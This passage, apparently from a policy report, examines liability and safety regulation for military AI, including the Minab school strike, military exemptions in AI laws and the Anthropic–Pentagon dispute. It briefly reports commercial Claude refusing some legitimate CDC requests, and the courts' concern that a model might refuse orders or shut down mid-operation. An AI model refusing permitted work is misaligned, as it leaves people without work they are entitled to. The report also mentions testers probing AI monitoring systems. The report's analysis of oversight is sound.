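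The family would also have to show that a warning would have prevented the strike, which could be difficult because officers had apparently already missed one warning. Palantir would cite the *Vincennes* decision to argue that it owed the children no duty of care. *Hencely* weakens that argument, since it concerned conduct the military had not authorised, but the Court did not consider a mistaken attack on civilians. Evidence about what the software displayed and what officers did next is probably classified, so the government could ask the judge to end the case.

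Anthropic would be easier to sue if it supplied much the same model that it sells to other customers, because it could not then easily rely on *Boyle*. But its connection with the deaths is weaker, because other companies' software and several people stood between Claude's answers and the missile. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The family would need records showing that Claude had identified the school as a target or summarised the intelligence wrongly, and the Pentagon controls most of those records.

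### Whether paying damages would make officials more careful

Congress could remove these obstacles by consenting to more lawsuits. Weil doubts that this would achieve much, because government officials respond more to political consequences than to economic ones. The officials responsible would not pay the damages themselves, and their agency usually wouldn't either, because a permanent Treasury fund pays most awards against the federal government.

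Even making the Pentagon pay directly might have little effect. At $10 million for each of the 156 deaths in O'Connor's count, the bill for Minab would be $1.56 billion, or about 0.16 per cent of a $1 trillion defence budget.

The aftermath of the Minab strike partly supports Weil. No court had ordered anyone to pay, but The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and began using more AI to check intelligence. Members of Congress had been pressing for answers, Stewart and Ali reported in July in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Sputnik reports that in September a UN fact-finding mission said there were reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by failing to verify the target.

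Political pressure is not a reliable substitute for damages, though. The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November. Foreign victims cannot vote, and political pressure at home had not prevented the earlier cuts to the staff responsible for protecting them. A company that injured as many people in Ohio would face lawsuits even if the public took no interest.

The United States has sometimes paid foreign victims without a court order. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on the airliner, as part of settling Iran's case at the International Court of Justice, but did not admit legal liability. The payment came eight years after the attack and mostly settled a dispute between governments, so it probably gave naval officers little reason to change how they used Aegis.

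Medical care shows that governments can function under ordinary liability. Patients at veterans' hospitals can sue over careless treatment, and the Treasury pays if they win. A payment can also get the doctor reported to a national database that future employers consult, which may worry the doctor more than the money. Serving soldiers could not claim for such mistakes until 2019, when Congress created a process for them after a campaign by Richard Stayskal, a Green Beret whose lung cancer had been missed by military doctors. The Defense Department decides these claims itself, and soldiers cannot appeal its decisions to a court.

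Environmental law is a harder test for Weil's view, because states can now fine federal sites, including military bases, that mishandle hazardous waste. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Energy Department for past violations at a uranium plant, but Congress changed the law within months to allow fines. Officials can also be prosecuted. In 1989 a jury convicted three civilian managers at the Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground of storing dangerous chemicals illegally, and an appeals court rejected their argument that federal employees were immune.

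Such rules seem to work less well on public bodies than on companies. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared how public and private facilities complied with American laws on clean air and safe drinking water. Public facilities broke the rules more often and were less likely to be punished. Most belonged to local governments, which have fewer ways to resist a regulator than the Pentagon.

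Secret sites can escape even these rules. In 1994 former workers at the Air Force base at Groom Lake in Nevada, often called Area 51, sued over illnesses they blamed on toxic waste burned in open pits. President Clinton exempted the base from any requirement under the hazardous waste law to disclose classified information. The courts accepted the government's claim of state secrets and ended the case. Clinton's successors renewed the exemption.

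## Why safety regulation stops short of the military

The hazardous waste law covered the base at Groom Lake, so President Clinton had to sign an exemption for it. Governments rarely need such an order for military AI, because the main AI safety laws have excluded the armed forces from the start.

### What the laws exclude

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers private contractors as well as armies. The EU had little power to do otherwise, since its treaties leave national security to each member state. The legislators add in the Act's preamble that public international law is the better framework for AI in war. That law restricts how armies fight but has no equivalent of the Act's duties to test frontier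 models and report serious incidents.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in 2024. Article 3(4) reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." This exclusion is broader than the EU's because it does not require a system to be exclusively military. Under Article 3(2), governments also need not apply the treaty to other national security work, such as domestic intelligence, but they are still expected to respect human rights law and democratic institutions when doing it.

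California's SB 53 has two exceptions for the federal government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer's safety framework need not cover the dangers of lawful military use of its model. The law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a developer and a federal agency. If a contract barred a developer from disclosing the failures of a classified system, for example, SB 53 could not require the developer to report them to California. New York's RAISE Act imposes duties on developers but not on the agencies that buy from them. The Constitution limits how much further a state could go, because the Supreme Court has held since 1819 that states cannot control federal operations.

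China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so the Chinese army needs no special exemption for its internal systems.

### Models with both civilian and military uses

The word "exclusively" matters in the EU because the leading models are general-purpose. A company that sells the same system to hospitals and to an army has to obey the Act because of the hospitals, but the Act does not cover the army's use. If the army lends its drone-search software to police looking for a missing child, the Act applies to the police work. It does not apply to an army that buys a civilian chatbot and uses it to plan attacks.

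Civilian safety rules can therefore protect a military customer indirectly. An army benefits from whatever testing the law required if it buys the public version of a model, but it may not if it orders its own version.

Anthropic's Claude Gov, built for national security customers, has different safeguards from the commercial Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each request a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. There can be good reasons for such a difference. In 2025, for example, the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose scientists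 have to study dangerous germs.

### The rules that armed forces write for themselves

The best-known American rule on military AI is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last rewritten in 2023. It mainly concerns weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve every shot. A commander who sends a drone to destroy any enemy radar it finds in a certain valley during the next hour may have exercised enough judgment by choosing the place and time.

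The directive requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal one, for urgent military need. Some defensive systems, such as guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, are exempt from the senior review. The directive also does not cover cyber weapons, and its special reviews are not aimed at software like Maven, which suggests targets to people. As a result, much of the military AI that mattered in 2026 is not subject to the directive's strictest checks.

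Military lawyers review new weapons too. Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires the countries that joined it to check whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States has not joined, but it conducts similar reviews under its own policy. A lawyer might ask whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a military target or whether it would hit civilians at random. Such reviews work well for an artillery shell, which behaves the same way for decades, but they are harder for an AI model that the supplier replaces every few months, because the lawyer who approved one version may know little about the next. Governments seldom publish these reviews.

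The Pentagon also tests what it buys. Congress created an independent testing office inside the department in 1983, and a major weapon normally cannot go into full production until it has been through realistic trials. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth roughly halved the office's staff in 2025. The rule on major weapons may never apply to an AI model bought as ordinary software. The department and outside cloud companies tested each new version of Claude before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision.

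### What the Pentagon's 2026 strategy puts first

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Its January memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not fully pursue the aims their makers or users intend.

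The memorandum gives no estimate of either risk, and it applies the same judgement to very different systems. One of its seven leading projects gives chatbots to three million staff, while another develops AI agents for tasks ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps that end in an attack. Poor alignment might waste staff time in the first project but could kill the wrong people in the second.

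The strategy also calls for suppliers to be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for choosing between them. METR's tester needed three weeks to attack just some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, which would leave nine days for everything else. The memorandum lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and it creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not found in a statute. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so on paper the board could waive much of it. Officials must report how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and what it does for the mission, but the unclassified text does not require them to count accidents.

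The table compares who carries out the safety playbook in the two settings. "Outsider" means someone independent of both the developer and the armed forces.

| Step | Commercial model | Military system | Can an outsider enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developer | Programme officials and military lawyers | Commercial: yes, under EU and state law. Military: no regulator can |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Developer, sometimes with outside testers | Military testers and contractors | Commercial: yes in the EU, partly in the states. Military: Congress can require it |
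| Safeguards | Developer | Developer, to the military's requirements | Commercial: yes in the EU, partly in the states. Military: mainly through the contract |
| Security | Developer | Developer and military security staff | Commercial: yes in the EU, partly in the states. Military: no regulator can |
| Outside audit | Auditor hired by the developer | Congress's auditors, if they investigate | Commercial: in Illinois from 2028. Military: auditors can criticise but not give orders |
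| Decision on release | Company leaders | Commanders and senior officials | Commercial: the EU can restrict or withdraw a model. Military: Congress can refuse the money |
| Incident reporting | Developer, to a public office | Units, to their superiors | Commercial: yes. Military: Congress can demand a report |

Congress is the only outside body with much power over military AI. It has to act case by case, without a regulator's standing duty to check.

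### The two limits Anthropic refused to drop

A supplier can also try to set safety rules through its contract, as Anthropic did. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

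That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he thought AI had made possible things that existing law was not written to handle. For instance, American agencies have bought phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. AI might be able to turn such records into a profile of every citizen, which no human staff could do.

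Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it still refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that the company was both too dangerous to deal with and too important to lose.

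Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to defence. American forces used Claude in the war on Iran, which began the next day.

### The conflicting court rulings

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that the designations rested on separate legal authority, which is why one could be blocked while the other remained in effect.

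Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on 27 August. The law at issue lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or spy on a national security system. The Pentagon had relied on a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic could do neither, because a model does not change once installed and the company has no access to it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

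Officials' behaviour also undermined their case. The day after the designation was finalised, the official who had written the memo emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on a new contract. Agencies later worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair process. She struck down that designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

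A month later, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the other designation, made under a 2018 law on federal purchasing. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that two of the three judges found Hegseth's decision reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. They worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing an operation to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

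The two courts' concerns about Claude could both be valid, though their verdicts are harder to reconcile. Anthropic may be unable to switch Claude off, as Lin found, and Claude might still refuse an order in the middle of a battle because of how the company trained it. If so, the appeals ruling is a problem for proposals to build AI that refuses unlawful orders, because the Pentagon could treat the refusals as a reason to exclude the supplier. The Pentagon could also test for refusals before installing the model, and Lin noted that it had not explained why its own tests would be insufficient.

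Neither case is necessarily over. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the other case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business.

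### How far a contract can restrain a government

Even before the dispute, Anthropic could not technically enforce its two limits or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. If an officer had used Claude to track protesters, Anthropic might have learned of it only from a leak. Asking questions was also risky. An Anthropic executive raised a military operation with a software vendor, and the Pentagon later cited this as a reason to distrust the company, although Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

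Anthropic's real leverage was that it could decline to supply its next model. That matters to a customer who wants every new model within 30 days, but only if no rival has one nearly as good. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. According to a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that the deal's protections were "safety theater". The government was in effect rewarding the supplier that asked for less, which adds to the pressure on companies to cut safety. If all the leading developers insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would find it much harder to refuse, but agreeing to do so could raise the same antitrust problems as a joint slowdown.

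Refusing the Pentagon's demands can also cost a company far more than the contract. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if restored, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. Its lawyer told the appeals court in May that a dissatisfied department could decline to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). When it requested a rehearing, the company warned that the September ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. The trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain.

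The August ruling gives companies some protection, because a government that punishes a supplier for its opinions may lose in court. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier, so a company that refuses to take part cannot stop the government from doing the same thing with another company's model.

The government also has a fair point about who should decide. Nobody elected Amodei, and a supplier that can forbid mass surveillance could also forbid a use of AI that most voters support. Legislation would answer this objection. A congressional ban on mass surveillance by AI would bind every supplier and agency, and a contract for "any lawful use" would automatically exclude it. The Pentagon's preferred wording limits military AI only as much as the law does, which is a problem mainly because the law restricts military AI so little.

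### The military's case for exemption

Armed forces have good reasons to avoid civilian regulation. They need to keep weaknesses secret, because an enemy who read in a public safety report that a drone could not recognise vehicles in snow would attack in snow. They also need to change equipment quickly. In Ukraine, both sides have had to keep changing their drones to get past new jamming, and soldiers waiting two months for a regulator's approval could die in the meantime. Finally, officers need to know that nobody outside the chain of command can stop a system in the middle of a battle.

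These reasons justify only a partial exemption. Secrecy is a reason not to publish test results, but inspectors with security clearances could read them in private. Urgency justifies a faster procedure in emergencies, but the Pentagon's strategy tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" even when they are buying office software. The chain of command is a reason not to give outsiders an off switch, though they could still test the system before delivery.

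Unsafe weapons also endanger the army that uses them, which makes them poor weapons however quickly they are delivered. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries, which are highly automated, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. After a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16, the pilot fired a missile at the radar.

Militaries already accept strict safety rules for other technology. A separate office controls the design, crew training and operation of the US Navy's reactors, which do not need a licence from the civilian nuclear regulator. The office's director normally serves eight years and so cannot easily be replaced for causing delays. The Navy has run reactors at sea since 1955 and reports no reactor accident. The armed services also certify their own aircraft and sometimes ground them. After an Osprey crashed off Japan in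 November 2023, killing eight people, the American military stopped flying the whole fleet for three months.

This is good evidence that safety and fighting are compatible, but it supports having a strong regulator inside the military more than it supports extending civilian law to the military. AI would be harder to supervise than reactors, because a reactor design lasts for decades and can be checked against well-understood physics. The 2026 strategy also makes the office that oversees military AI responsible for speeding up deployment, which is nearly the opposite of the reactor office's job.

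The armed forces may also be less careful with AI than with reactors, because some of its mistakes harm only outsiders. A reactor accident would kill the Navy's own sailors, and a faulty aircraft kills its crew, so the military has strong reasons to prevent both. It has a similar reason to prevent AI from attacking its own planes. But when AI helps select the wrong building in another country, the dead are foreigners who usually cannot sue. Internal safety rules are likely to be weakest for such uses.
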